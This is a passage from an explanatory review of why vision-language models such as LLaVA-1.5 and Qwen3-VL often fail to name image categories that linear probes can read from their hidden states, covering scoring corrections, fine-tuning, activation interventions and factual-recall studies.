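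The simplest way to provide a list is to write it into the question. Most open models of LLaVA-1.5's generation could handle only about 4,000 tokens, too few for the 1,000 ImageNet names, so Zhang and colleagues tried shorter lists. Each contained the right name and others picked at random. They gave the same lists to CLIP, which matched pictures to sentences without any labelled examples. The table shows accuracy in percent.

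| Names in the list | LLaVA-1.5, ImageNet | CLIP, ImageNet | LLaVA-1.5, flowers | CLIP, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.3 | 99.8 | 67.1 | 96.9 |
| 5 | 92.3 | 99.2 | 50.5 | 92.8 |
| 20 | 82.0 | 97.5 | 29.6 | 85.7 |
| 100 | 46.6 | 92.7 | 10.0 | 76.3 |

LLaVA-1.5 is much less accurate when the question lists many names. Its accuracy falls 35 points when the list grows from 20 to 100 ImageNet names, while CLIP's falls less than 5. With all 196 car labels in the question, LLaVA-1.5 still named no cars correctly. On flowers it does poorly even with two names, where guessing would be right half the time, so the number of names can't be the whole problem there.

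Zhang and colleagues also used the full list without writing it into the question. They computed the probability that the model would answer with each name on the list, then took the most probable name as its answer. This takes a separate computation for every name, or 1,000 for each ImageNet picture, so they tested only 1,000 random pictures from each collection. The sampling error is at most about 1.6 points.

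Names with several tokens complicate the comparison. Summing the log probabilities of a name's tokens puts long names at a disadvantage. Averaging them instead removes this penalty. Zhang and colleagues tried both methods.

A second problem is that the model finds some names more likely than others whatever the picture shows. To correct for this, they asked the same question without the picture and combined the two results:

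score(name) = t × p(name | picture, question) + (1 − t) × p(name | question)

When t is greater than 1, the second term is negative, so a name scores lower the more likely it is without the picture. Suppose "beagle" has a probability of 0.05 with the picture and 0.04 without it, while "basset" has 0.04 with the picture and 0.01 without it. The uncorrected choice is "beagle". With t = 2, "beagle" scores 2 × 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.06 and "basset" scores 2 × 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.07, so the choice changes to "basset", which is four times as likely with the picture as without it.

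The table compares these methods with the free answers and the probes. The last column is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of the corrected scores.

| Model | Image set | Free answer | Names scored, sum | Names scored, average | Average, corrected | Probe | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | ImageNet | 22.8 | 34.8 | 35.3 | 47.6 | 77.1 | 29.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Flowers102 | 5.9 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 26.8 | 96.2 | 69.4 |
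| LLaVA-1.5 | Stanford Cars | 0.0 | 26.7 | 18.2 | 48.8 | 82.8 | 34.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Caltech101 | 47.1 | 77.8 | 65.6 | 85.6 | 97.3 | 11.7 |
| BLIP-2 | ImageNet | 25.3 | 21.0 | 5.1 | 38.7 | 81.4 | 42.7 |
| BLIP-2 | Flowers102 | 27.0 | 34.8 | 19.9 | 54.1 | 98.9 | 44.8 |
| BLIP-2 | Stanford Cars | 0.0 | 48.8 | 1.2 | 69.2 | 92.6 | 23.4 |
| BLIP-2 | Caltech101 | 46.9 | 36.8 | 12.3 | 70.3 | 98.0 | 27.7 |

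On ImageNet, the list and the correction together close 24.8 points of LLaVA's 54.3-point gap, a little under half. They close more than half of the gap on cars, where the free answers failed largely because only the full label counted as correct. On flowers, they close less than a quarter.

Without the correction, scoring the names can be less accurate than letting the model write its own answer. BLIP-2's accuracy on ImageNet falls from 25.3% to 5.1% when the token scores are averaged. Its results on cars suggest one reason. Car labels are long, and their later tokens are often easy to predict from the earlier ones, so they can outweigh the few tokens that distinguish one car from another. The correction largely cancels these easy tokens because they are about as likely without the picture as with it.

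The formula doesn't specify t, and Zhang and colleagues tried several values. If they chose the value that scored best on the test pictures, the corrected figures are slightly too high. Even so, the list alone doesn't account for the gap on any of the four collections.

### What the labelled pictures are worth

Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP with and without labelled pictures, which gives a rough idea of how much the labelled pictures help. CLIP's accuracy on flowers is 76.0% when it matches pictures to sentences and 98.6% with a trained probe. It has the full list of names both times, so the 22.6-point difference comes mostly from the labels. The table compares these gains with the gaps that remained for LLaVA-1.5 after the correction.

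| Image set | CLIP, no labels | CLIP, probe | Gain from labels | LLaVA's remaining gap | Gap minus gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.8 | 85.2 | 10.4 | 29.5 | 19.1 |
| Flowers102 | 76.0 | 98.6 | 22.6 | 69.4 | 46.8 |
| Stanford Cars | 77.5 | 91.5 | 14.0 | 34.0 | 20.0 |
| Caltech101 | 95.8 | 97.6 | 1.8 | 11.7 | 9.9 |

If labels helped LLaVA's probe as much as they helped CLIP's, roughly 19 points of the original 54 on ImageNet would remain. The true remainder could well be smaller. CLIP was trained to match pictures with text directly, so labels help it less than they help a model that has learned few links between its visual vectors and the names.

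Zhang and colleagues also trained the models themselves on the labelled pictures, with each label turned into an answer to the usual question. They trained only the projector. LLaVA-1.5 then correctly named 85.7% of the ImageNet pictures, 97.6% of the flowers, 90.4% of the cars and 97.5% of the Caltech101 pictures. All four figures are higher than the probe's on the original model.

When LLaVA's projector is trained on the same labels as the probe, the stated answer is no longer at a disadvantage. But this comparison favours the stated answer, because the projector has about 21 million weights, five times as many as the ImageNet probe, and training it changes every hidden state that follows. The result shows that the language model can produce the names when it receives suitable inputs, but not that the original hidden states needed only a small change to yield the right answer.

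### Twenty examples per category

A probe that needs 1,280 pictures of each category can learn a great deal from them. Mitra, Huang and colleagues used only 20 per category in *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features*. Their method, Sparse Attention Vectors, reads the output of individual attention heads. Each layer has several heads, and each head computes its own vector before the layer combines them.

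The method records every head's vector h at the last token of the prompt and averages the vectors for each category c over its n labelled examples:

μ_c = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ

Each head then classifies a picture as the category whose average has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's vector. The method tests all the heads on the labelled examples and keeps the 20 most accurate, less than 5% of the heads. These 20 heads vote on the category of each new picture. The method changes no weights, so it uses the labels only to compute the averages and choose the heads.

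Mitra and colleagues compared the head method with three ways of getting an answer in text. The first was a plain question, and the second added four worked examples to the prompt. The third was LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's weights, using as many labelled examples as the head method. The models chose among 16 categories on ImageNet and among four on the other collections, including EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures of different types of land use.

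| Model | Image set | Plain question | Four examples in prompt | After LoRA | Attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | EuroSAT | 66.5 | 47.1 | 85.0 | 86.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Pets | 88.1 | 63.9 | 96.8 | 97.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | ImageNet | 92.5 | 49.0 | 93.2 | 97.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Flowers | 83.2 | 63.8 | 91.2 | 99.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | CUB | 85.3 | 60.6 | 91.8 | 97.5 |
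| Qwen2-VL-7B | EuroSAT | 54.7 | 29.4 | 72.9 | 79.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Pets | 92.6 | 43.5 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | ImageNet | 84.4 | 43.8 | 96.4 | 97.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Flowers | 93.7 | 59.4 | 97.1 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | CUB | 93.2 | 48.4 | 95.0 | 98.7 |

The attention-head probe beats the plain question by 11.8 points on average. After LoRA fine-tuning, which lets the model learn from labelled examples as the probe does, the average gap shrinks by about 70%, to 3.5 points. The remaining gap is close to zero for pets but 8.4 points for LLaVA-OneVision on flowers.

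Examples in the prompt made the answers much worse in every case. Mitra and colleagues suspect that training the models to follow instructions disrupted an earlier ability to learn from such examples. Whatever the cause, a low score with such prompts is poor evidence that labelled examples can't help a model name things.

On EuroSAT, almost the whole gap between LLaVA-OneVision's plain answers and its attention heads comes from the labelled examples the heads were given. The plain answers are 20.2 points behind, but it would be misleading to read this as a serious failure to express what the model has. The SigLIP encoder improved by a similar amount when it was given labels. It got 63.9% by matching pictures to sentences without labels, slightly below the assistant's plain answers in the mid-60s, and 88.2% by using labelled examples to classify by category averages. The attention heads and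 the LoRA-trained answers, which also used labels, scored between 85% and 88%.

### Reading the category from the first word's scores

In *The First to Know*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked LLaVA-1.5 for a one-word label for the object in the foreground of each picture. They trained a classifier on the scores the model gave to all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary just before it wrote the first word of its answer, using 16 labelled pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The classifier was linear discriminant analysis, which draws straight boundaries between categories based on their average scores and how scores vary around those averages. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

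| Model | Stated answer | Classifier on first-word scores |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.12 | 67.62 |
| InstructBLIP | 55.10 | 73.71 |

CLIP reached 76.20% by matching pictures to sentences, without labelled pictures.

The stated answers score far higher than the 22.8% that Zhang and colleagues reported for LLaVA-1.5, mainly because the rule for a correct answer seems to be different. Zhao and colleagues' baseline appears to follow an earlier method they describe, which uses CLIP's text encoder to find the category name most similar to the model's answer. An answer close to the right name can then count as correct. The stated answer is thus matched to a closed list after the model gives it, and the gap between LLaVA's probe and its stated answer shrinks to 10.5 points.

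A classifier on the word scores is less different from a probe on the last hidden state than it may seem. If U is the output layer's matrix, the scores for a hidden state h are Uh. A linear classifier with weights A on those scores computes

A(Uh) = (AU)h

and AU is itself a linear probe on h. The result therefore confirms that information about the category is present in the hidden state from which the model picks its first word. It also gives a sense of how few labels are enough. Zhang and colleagues' probe on the last token reached 76.9% with about 80 times as many pictures, only 9 points more, although the two groups used different questions and classifiers.

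Zhao and colleagues then used LoRA to train LLaVA on the same labelled pictures. In one version they trained the finished model further, and in another they added the new examples to its original instruction data and repeated that stage of training. Both versions named ImageNet pictures more accurately than before, but neither matched the classifier trained on the original model's scores.

This seems to conflict with the result of training the projector, where the stated answer overtook the probe. A likely reason is the amount of data. Zhang and colleagues used all 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, while Zhao and colleagues used 16,000 and mixed them with examples from five other tasks, such as recognising questions that have no answer. With few labels, a linear classifier seems to learn the categories faster than the model learns to name them. Mitra and colleagues' results are consistent with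 this, though LoRA came much closer when the list had only four or 16 names.

### Newer models

The tests in Yu and colleagues' benchmark, FG-BMK, include models from 2025. For four image collections, Yu and colleagues report the accuracy of both linear probes and answers to multiple-choice questions. The two specialised collections are MTARSI, which has remote-sensing images of 27 types of aircraft, and SkinCon, which has pictures of skin conditions in 48 categories. Each table cell gives the multiple-choice accuracy first and the probe's accuracy second.

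| Model | FGVC-Aircraft | Stanford Dogs | SkinCon | MTARSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 58.75 / 62.46 | 68.81 / 80.73 | 41.81 / 81.29 | 60.32 / 94.79 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 94.84 / 62.07 | 96.74 / 79.07 | 60.81 / 70.89 | 70.11 / 93.20 |
| Qwen3-VL | 92.29 / 55.65 | 96.28 / 77.29 | 66.51 / 72.48 | 71.34 / 96.03 |
| InternVL3 | 85.48 / 45.42 | 92.02 / 73.90 | 60.81 / 69.72 | 64.11 / 88.71 |

For the three newer models, the stated answers do much better than the probe on ordinary photographs of aircraft and dogs, but the probe does better on the two specialised collections. Yu and colleagues conclude that visual detail still limits the models in common domains, while in specialised ones the models fail to connect the detail they have with the right concepts. They attribute this failure to a shortage of specialised training data.

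The two numbers in a cell can't be compared directly, because the probe on aircraft chooses among all 100 models, while the question offers a short list from the same parent category. The number of options can change accuracy considerably. Using the same visual vectors, CLIP identified cars correctly 85.4% of the time with 100 names and 99.1% with five. Qwen2.5-VL's aircraft scores of 94.84% on the question and 62.07% with the probe therefore don't show that its answers contain more detail than its visual features, or that those features are poor.

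These probes also read visual features, not the hidden states of the language model. The difference on MTARSI is therefore closer to the gap between the encoder baseline and the stated answer than to the gap between a language-model probe and the stated answer. It can't show whether the language model loses the information about aircraft type or only fails to name the type.

On MTARSI, the probe on Qwen3-VL picks the right type out of 27 for 96.03% of pictures, while the model's stated answers are right 71.34% of the time with fewer options. Giving both the same list could only widen the gap. The model did even worse on true-or-false questions about the same pictures, getting 62.87% right where guessing gives 50%. A lack of visual detail can hardly be the main cause of these errors. But the probe learned the 27 types from labels, and the model may never have learned what some of them look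 like from above.

Birds are an exception among the common domains. Qwen2.5-VL chose the right species in 74.04% of multiple-choice questions on CUB, while its probe reached 85.62% when choosing among all 200 species. For InternVL3, the figures were 61.18% and 69.41%. The wrong options were species of the same genus, which makes even a short list difficult.

A model's measured accuracy can depend greatly on the wrong options it is given. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024, on 625 ImageNet pictures. Its accuracy was 99.62% with three random wrong names, 90.66% when the wrong names were categories that another classifier often confused with the right one, and 74.69% with all 1,000 names in the question. The gap between the probe and the stated answer can therefore be almost zero with an easy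 list, even if the model makes many mistakes with the full one.

Newer models can take in all 1,000 names at once, so Kisel and colleagues could also give several of them the full closed list. They used 31,250 pictures from 625 categories, leaving out most wildlife that only experts can tell apart. The models still gave names that weren't on the list, LLaVA-OneVision in 26.8% of cases and Qwen3-VL in 10.5%. One method counted these answers as wrong, and another used a text encoder to replace them with the nearest name on the list. A third asked for a free answer and used the encoder to match it to the nearest listed name.

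| Model | Listed, exact name | Listed, nearest name | Free answer, nearest name | Best method, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 43.40 | 52.66 | 62.00 | 70.58 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 64.14 | 64.31 | 59.23 | 72.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 63.86 | 66.74 | 68.74 | 76.68 |
| GPT-4o | 75.40 | 76.40 | 70.92 | 82.36 |

For two of the four models, free-form answers scored with sensible matching did better than answers chosen from a list. Requiring the exact name may therefore account for much of the 54-point gap in LLaVA-1.5.

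The last column uses new labels that Kisel and colleagues collected by hand. They found that about 38% of the pictures show objects from more than one category, and they accepted any correct name. They also counted every answer as correct for the 4% of pictures that show none of the categories, which raises all the scores a little. The new labels raised Qwen3-VL's score by 7.9 points and lowered the score of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, by 0.1.

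Labelled examples can also teach a classifier which object ImageNet's labellers tended to pick when a photograph shows several. If a photograph shows a diver with sunglasses and the official label is "sunglasses", an assistant that answers "scuba diver" has no information about that tendency. On the 1,894 pictures with a single correct category that differed from the official one, EVA-02 was right 26.82% of the time and Qwen3-VL 37.91%. Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet probe was also trained on the official labels, so it probably benefited in the same way.

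With the new labels, SigLIP 2, an encoder that matched pictures to names, reached 87.12% without training on ImageNet's labels. Qwen3-VL was 10.4 points behind, compared with 15.4 points with the original labels. The newer assistants still trail a good encoder on equal lists, but by much less than LLaVA-1.5 did. Kisel and colleagues trained no probes on hidden states, so their results don't show how much of the remaining difference arises inside the language model.

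### A fair test

A fair test would use the same open vision-language model, pictures and list of names for both the probe and the stated answer. For aircraft, each question could offer four aircraft models from the same family. The stated answer would be the option with the highest corrected probability, which avoids disputes about wording. The probe would read the hidden state of the last token before the reply, and researchers would compare only its outputs for the four names offered. This needs no extra training, because a probe for 100 aircraft has a separate output for each. A second probe, on the encoder's output, would be tested the same way.

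A fair comparison would give the probes and the model the same number of labelled pictures per category, for example one, four and 16. The probes would be trained on these pictures, and the model would be fine-tuned on them with LoRA. If a few pictures were enough for the model's answers to match the probe trained on its hidden states from before fine-tuning, the original gap would mostly reflect the labels that the probe had and the model lacked. If the probe stayed well ahead at every number of pictures, the model would have a problem with naming that training on the same labels doesn't easily fix.

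A model fine-tuned with LoRA can learn either the names themselves or the habit of choosing carefully between similar ones. To tell these apart, researchers could train it on half of the categories and test it on the other half. He, Geng and Peng came close to this with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which also improved on bird species outside its training set. The model received no labels for those species, so learning their names in training can't explain the improvement.

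## Whether the model uses the category that a probe finds

Even in a fair test, a probe could be more accurate than the stated answer by using information that has no effect on that answer. In the second version of the toy example, the second number in the hidden state separated beagles from basset hounds, but the output layer gave it no weight. To find out whether a model uses a category, researchers change its hidden states during a run and see whether the answer changes.

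### Erasing, adding and swapping

One kind of intervention erases the category. The researcher trains a probe, takes the direction w along which it separates two categories, and removes that part of the hidden state before the run continues:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

In the toy example w is (0, 1), so erasing this direction changes the beagle's hidden state from (5, 1) to (5, 0). With the first set of breed rows, "beagle" and "basset" then both score 3.0, so the model has no basis for choosing between them. With the second set they score 3.5 and 2.5, as before. A drop in accuracy after the erasure therefore suggests that the model was using the direction.

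In a real model, other directions may encode the same category. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a procedure that repeatedly trains a probe and erases what it finds. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) measured how much such an erasure harms a language model's performance on its main task. But removing anything from a hidden state may do some harm, so *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists two further checks. The harm should exceed that from removing the same amount of random information, and restoring the erased information should undo most of the harm.

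Researchers can also push a hidden state towards another category. They average the hidden states for pictures of each category, subtract one average from the other, and add a multiple of the difference:

h′ = h + α (μ_beagle − μ_basset)

In the toy example, the difference is (0, 2). Adding it once to the basset's (5, −1) gives the beagle's (5, 1), and the free answer is still "dog". Adding it six times gives (5, 11). With the first set of breed rows, "beagle" then scores 5.2 against 5 for "dog", so the model outputs the breed. But the second number is only −1 or 1 for the two photographs. Adding a large multiple of a direction can show that the direction is able to change the answer, even if it never does so for real pictures.

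A failed push is also hard to interpret. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an attempt to steer a text-only model towards a different answer by pushing along a direction taken from a probe. To check the method, the researchers also pushed at the position where the model gives its answer, where the push should have worked. This changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion about whether the model used the direction.

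The remaining method swaps hidden states between two pictures. The researcher runs the model on a beagle and on a basset hound with the same question, then repeats the basset run with some of its hidden states replaced by those from the beagle run. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, score the effect as

R = (P_swap − P_basset) / (P_beagle − P_basset)

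Each P is the probability that the model answers "beagle" in one of three runs: the run with the swap, the ordinary basset run and the ordinary beagle run. If these probabilities are 0.62, 0.02 and 0.82, in that order, R is 0.75.

Swapped states are realistic because a real picture produced them, but they carry over everything that differs between the two pictures, including pose and background. Swapping every image token before the first layer gives the model the other picture, so it will answer as it would for that picture. Swapping fewer tokens, or swapping at later layers, is more useful because it shows which tokens and layers affect the answer. Swapping only the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's direction, w, would test whether the model uses that direction.

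### Pushing LLaVA-NeXT towards another category

Rajaram and colleagues used probes and interventions on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT. Throughout the language model, their ImageNet probes on the averaged image tokens did about as well as classifiers trained on the output of image networks that learn without labels.

For the interventions, they drew 50 random pairs of categories. For each pair, they added the difference between the two categories' average hidden states to every image token at one layer while the model answered questions about a picture from one of the categories, such as what the object was for or how large it usually is. GPT-4o mini then rated how far the reply had moved towards the other category and whether it still made sense, and human raters largely agreed with its ratings. In one example, a weaker intervention changed the description of a live chicken to one of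 a roast chicken, and a stronger intervention changed it to one of a pizza.

The pushes worked best in the early and middle layers. Similarly, setting all the image tokens to zero in the early layers ruined the descriptions, but doing so after layer 12 of 32 hardly affected their coherence. The probes still classified pictures well in these later layers, so the category evidently remains readable in the image tokens after it has lost most of its influence on the answer.

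The labels that define the pairs could in principle have created these directions. To test this, Rajaram and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns, without category labels, to rebuild hidden states from a small number of features. A combination of 20 of its 32,000 features steered the model about as well as the original difference. The directions are therefore probably part of how the model itself encodes pictures.

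Rajaram and colleagues derived directions from the category names, taking some from the output layer's rows for the names and others from the hidden states of the written words. When they added these directions to the image tokens, they did no better than with random ones. LLaVA-NeXT thus seems to encode a pictured category differently from a written one, at least in the layers where the image tokens matter.

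These results are good evidence that LLaVA-NeXT uses differences between categories as dissimilar as a chicken and a pizza. They are weaker evidence that it uses differences between dog breeds, because random pairs of ImageNet categories are rarely as similar as two breeds. The pushes also used differences between averages, which may not point in the same direction as the probe's weights. Some of the questions named the target category, which may have made it easier for the model to mention it.

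### Swapping pictures in newer models

Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, found a similar difference between what probes can read and what the model uses in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. They swapped image tokens between matched drawings that differed in one feature, such as an object's colour or the shape of a partly hidden object. For comparison, they swapped in tokens from an unrelated drawing with the same answer as the original. In the early and middle layers, tokens from the matched drawing moved the scores towards that drawing's answer more often than tokens from the unrelated drawing did. This effect was less consistent at the last layer tested, although probes could still read some of the features in late layers.

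Salazar and colleagues found that the image tokens mattered into later layers in Qwen3-VL-4B. When the model had to name an object without a list of options, swapping the image tokens had a strong effect throughout the network, while swapping the question's tokens had no effect at any layer. Yet blocking the last token from attending to the image tokens did not reduce accuracy on photographs.

This seems to happen because the question's tokens hold a spare copy of the object's identity. Salazar and colleagues replaced the photograph with random noise and copied in the question tokens' hidden states from a normal run, and the model still named 81.9% of the objects. They conclude that blocking a route shows what a model could do without it, rather than what it normally does. LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions may likewise have survived the zeroing of image tokens because the text tokens compensated,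 so the weakening of the pushes is better evidence that late image tokens matter little.

LLaVA-1.5 may rely more on the question's tokens than Qwen3-VL does. The swaps gave the same broad pattern in both models. But when Salazar and colleagues stopped the question's tokens from attending to the picture, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on simple shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no picture, while Qwen3-VL's accuracy did not fall.

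Both swapping studies kept only pairs of pictures for which the model had answered correctly. They therefore show how a model uses categories it can name, but the dispute is about categories that a probe finds and the model gets wrong.

A model can also use information too weakly to determine its answer. Zhou found this with the distance between a worker and an excavator. Moving the worker closer raised the two models' hazard scores in 79% and 73% of scenes, so the distance affected their output. But the models still called 74% and 100% of the safe scenes hazardous, and neither steering nor changing attention heads and neurons removed this bias.

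### Questions that depend on the category

A behavioural test can include pictures that the model names wrongly. If the model uses the right category internally and only fails to name it, it should answer other questions about the object nearly as well from the picture as from the name.

Zhang and colleagues built ImageWikiQA, a set of questions of this kind. They gave GPT-4 the Wikipedia page for each ImageNet category and had it write multiple-choice questions that called the pictured object only "this object". A picture of a guinea pig, for example, comes with a question about the animal's native region. They kept the questions that GPT-4 could answer when told the category but not otherwise. The final set has 2,000 questions with four options each, so random guessing gives 25.0% accuracy.

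LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 38.0% from the pictures, 13.0 points above guessing, and 55.9% when told the category, 30.9 points above guessing. The model lacks many of the facts even when given the name, so 55.9% is the sensible ceiling for the picture score.

A rough calculation suggests how often the category was available to the model. Suppose it scores 55.9% on pictures whose category it can use and 25.0% on the rest. If it can use the category for a share q of the pictures, its expected score is

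55.9q + 25.0(1 − q)

The table applies this to three accuracies on ImageNet from earlier sections.

| The model can use the category whenever | Share of pictures (%) | Expected score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| its free answer is right | 22.8 | 32.0 |
| the corrected scores for all 1,000 names are right | 47.6 | 39.7 |
| the probe on its last layer is right | 77.1 | 48.8 |

The model scored 38.0%, more than 10 points below the score expected if it could use everything the probe finds, and the sampling error is only about one point. Its score is close to that expected if it could use the category about as often as it can pick the name from a list. The model may be able to use the category even less often than that, because knowing only that the object is a dog is sometimes enough to rule out wrong options.

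Zhang and colleagues then trained LLaVA on ImageNet together with its original instruction data. Its accuracy at naming ImageNet pictures rose to 84.4%, and its ImageWikiQA score rose to 49.8%, close to the 51.1% that the formula predicts. ImageNet labels contain no facts about native regions, so the language model presumably had those facts already and the training let it retrieve them from a picture. This supports the view that before the training, the model largely couldn't use the category, rather than just failing to name it.

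Being able to name things is not enough, however. Training on ImageNet alone lowered the ImageWikiQA score to 30.6%, apparently because the model lost some of its ability to answer other kinds of questions.

The calculation relies on averages. A more direct test would divide the pictures that LLaVA misnames into those the probe classifies correctly and those it doesn't. If LLaVA answered questions about both groups equally well, the category that the probe finds would not be helping LLaVA answer.

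### Facts about things the model can name

Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, tested seven assistants from the LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V families on everyday objects, dishes, landmarks and handwritten digits. They asked each question in two versions, one that gave the name and one that referred to the picture. For example, "5 + 17" became "the digit in the image + 17". They controlled for misnaming when comparing the two versions.

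They kept a question only if the model could identify what the picture showed and could answer correctly when given both the picture and the name. They also discarded questions that it could answer without the name when shown a meaningless picture. On the remaining questions, the models were right 84.70% of the time when the question gave the name and 42.05% when they had only the picture. For the digits, the figures were 98.66% and 31.28%.

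The filters exaggerate the difference somewhat, because they select questions that the model can answer from the name, and discarding the guessable ones mainly lowers the score from the picture. Even so, in the digit examples, a model can say that the picture shows a 5 and then fail to add 17 to that number.

Ashok and colleagues also trained a linear probe to detect these failures in a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, using the last token's hidden state after layer 20. The probe was right in 92.55% of cases for landmarks and 99.34% for digits, compared with 52.80% and 81.46% for always predicting the more common outcome. On OKVQA, a general collection of knowledge questions about pictures, it was right in 64.32% of cases, compared with 51.34% for the more common outcome. The high scores may partly come from recognising particular objects or questions that the model tends to get wrong, which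 is a version of the general objection to probes. But OKVQA also includes errors with other causes, such as misidentified objects, which would make failures harder to predict.

Ashok and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the output layer to earlier hidden states, to see when an answer becomes probable. Correct answers tended to gain most of their probability in layers 15 to 25, and wrong answers in later layers.

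Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, attribute such failures to timing. Earlier research had found that language models retrieve facts about a named thing in the early layers, in the small networks that compute f at the positions of the name's tokens. If the question contains the words "Perito Moreno Glacier", these layers can retrieve the fact that the glacier is in Argentina. If the question refers only to a picture, the model must first identify what the picture shows. If it does so only in the middle layers, the hidden states have already passed the layers that retrieve the facts. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) had proposed the same explanation for text-only questions that take two steps.

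Venhoff and colleagues compared 14 assistants with language models that received the name in text, again discarding pictures that the assistant misidentified. Eleven of the assistants recalled fewer facts. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 questions that six of them answered correctly, first directly and then after a prompt to reason step by step.

| Assistant | Name, direct | Picture, direct | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
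|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |

The LLaVA models lose more than a third of their correct answers when they have to work from the picture, while Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 lose few or none. The comparison for LLaVA-1.5 is slightly inexact because Venhoff and colleagues used the chat version of Llama 2 instead of Vicuna, the language model in LLaVA-1.5.

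Reasoning step by step lets the model describe the image before it retrieves a fact. This helped most of the assistants more than it helped the language models, which fits the idea that a category becomes usable once it is in the text. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose answers often became less structured.

Layer-by-layer probes support the timing explanation. Venhoff and colleagues trained the probes on the averaged hidden states of the question's tokens to distinguish 50 ImageNet categories. In the LLaVA models, accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose sharply from the middle layers on, while in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL it was high in every layer.

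These probes measured when information about the category reached the question's tokens. Rajaram and colleagues' probes could read the category from LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens in the early layers, so "recognised too late" is a little misleading for this family of models. It would be more accurate to say that the category is present early, but in a form that the fact-retrieving layers can't use.

Interventions by Venhoff and colleagues support the same conclusion. For each LLaVA model, they chose 100 questions that the language model had answered correctly and LLaVA had not. They took the outputs of the language model's early feed-forward networks at the name's tokens and inserted them into LLaVA's early layers. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at random positions.

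The 19-point difference probably overstates the effect. The researchers chose the insertion position by calculating where it would most favour the language model's answer, which was correct on all these questions. The inserted outputs may also have contained the fact itself.

Copying LLaVA's own image-token states from later layers back into earlier ones corrected only 13% of the answers, slightly fewer than the random insertions did. If the only problem were that the image tokens develop a usable category too late, this copying should have corrected more.

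Both studies of factual recall support the view that models can't use the category over the view that they just don't state it. The models could name what the pictures showed, but many couldn't use that identification to retrieve a fact in the same step. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL were exceptions. Both studies discarded misidentified pictures, so neither directly tested whether a model can use a breed that a probe finds but the model fails to name.

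Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, kept the misidentified pictures in their analysis. They tested four current models that reason at length before answering, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, on 1,257 knowledge questions about pictures. In 76.3% of the wrong answers, the model had misidentified what was in the picture. When the question gave the right name, the models answered 84.9% of these questions correctly. The models had the facts, but any trace of the right category in their hidden states wasn't enough to retrieve them.

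By contrast, a smaller result in *GraphSeer* (2026) suggests that a model may use some categories it can't name. Qwen3.5-27B could name the pictured thing for 35% and 47% of the queries in two collections. It correctly answered 6% and 11% of the queries from the photograph, and 8% and 14% when the question included the name. It therefore did about three-quarters as well with the photograph as with the name, even though it could name fewer than half of the things shown. But famous things are easier to recognise and their facts are better known, which would produce the same pattern. The samples are also small. With 500 queries per collection, each score represents only 30 to 70 correct answers.

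## Why the name is not produced

Suppose a probe reads "beagle" from a model's last hidden state, but the model writes "dog". Training may never have linked what a beagle looks like to the word "beagle". Or the link may exist, but the model tends to produce more familiar words. In the toy example, the output layer that did not use the breed had no link, while the one that ranked the right breed just below "dog" had the link but scored the more familiar word higher.

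If the link between picture and name is missing, the model should do poorly even when it only has to choose between two breeds, and training on pictures paired with names should fix the problem. If the cause is habit, training that changes only how the model answers should get it to produce names that were not included in that training.

### Rare names in the training data

Zhang and colleagues counted how often each category name occurred in the text used in LLaVA-1.5's two training stages. On ImageNet, the model's stated answer was right 82.7% of the time for names that occurred more than 10,000 times and 3.0% of the time for names that occurred fewer than 10 times. The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.76, where 1 means that both put the categories in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

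| Model | ImageNet | Flowers102 | Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| CLIP encoder | −0.13 | 0.30 | −0.03 |

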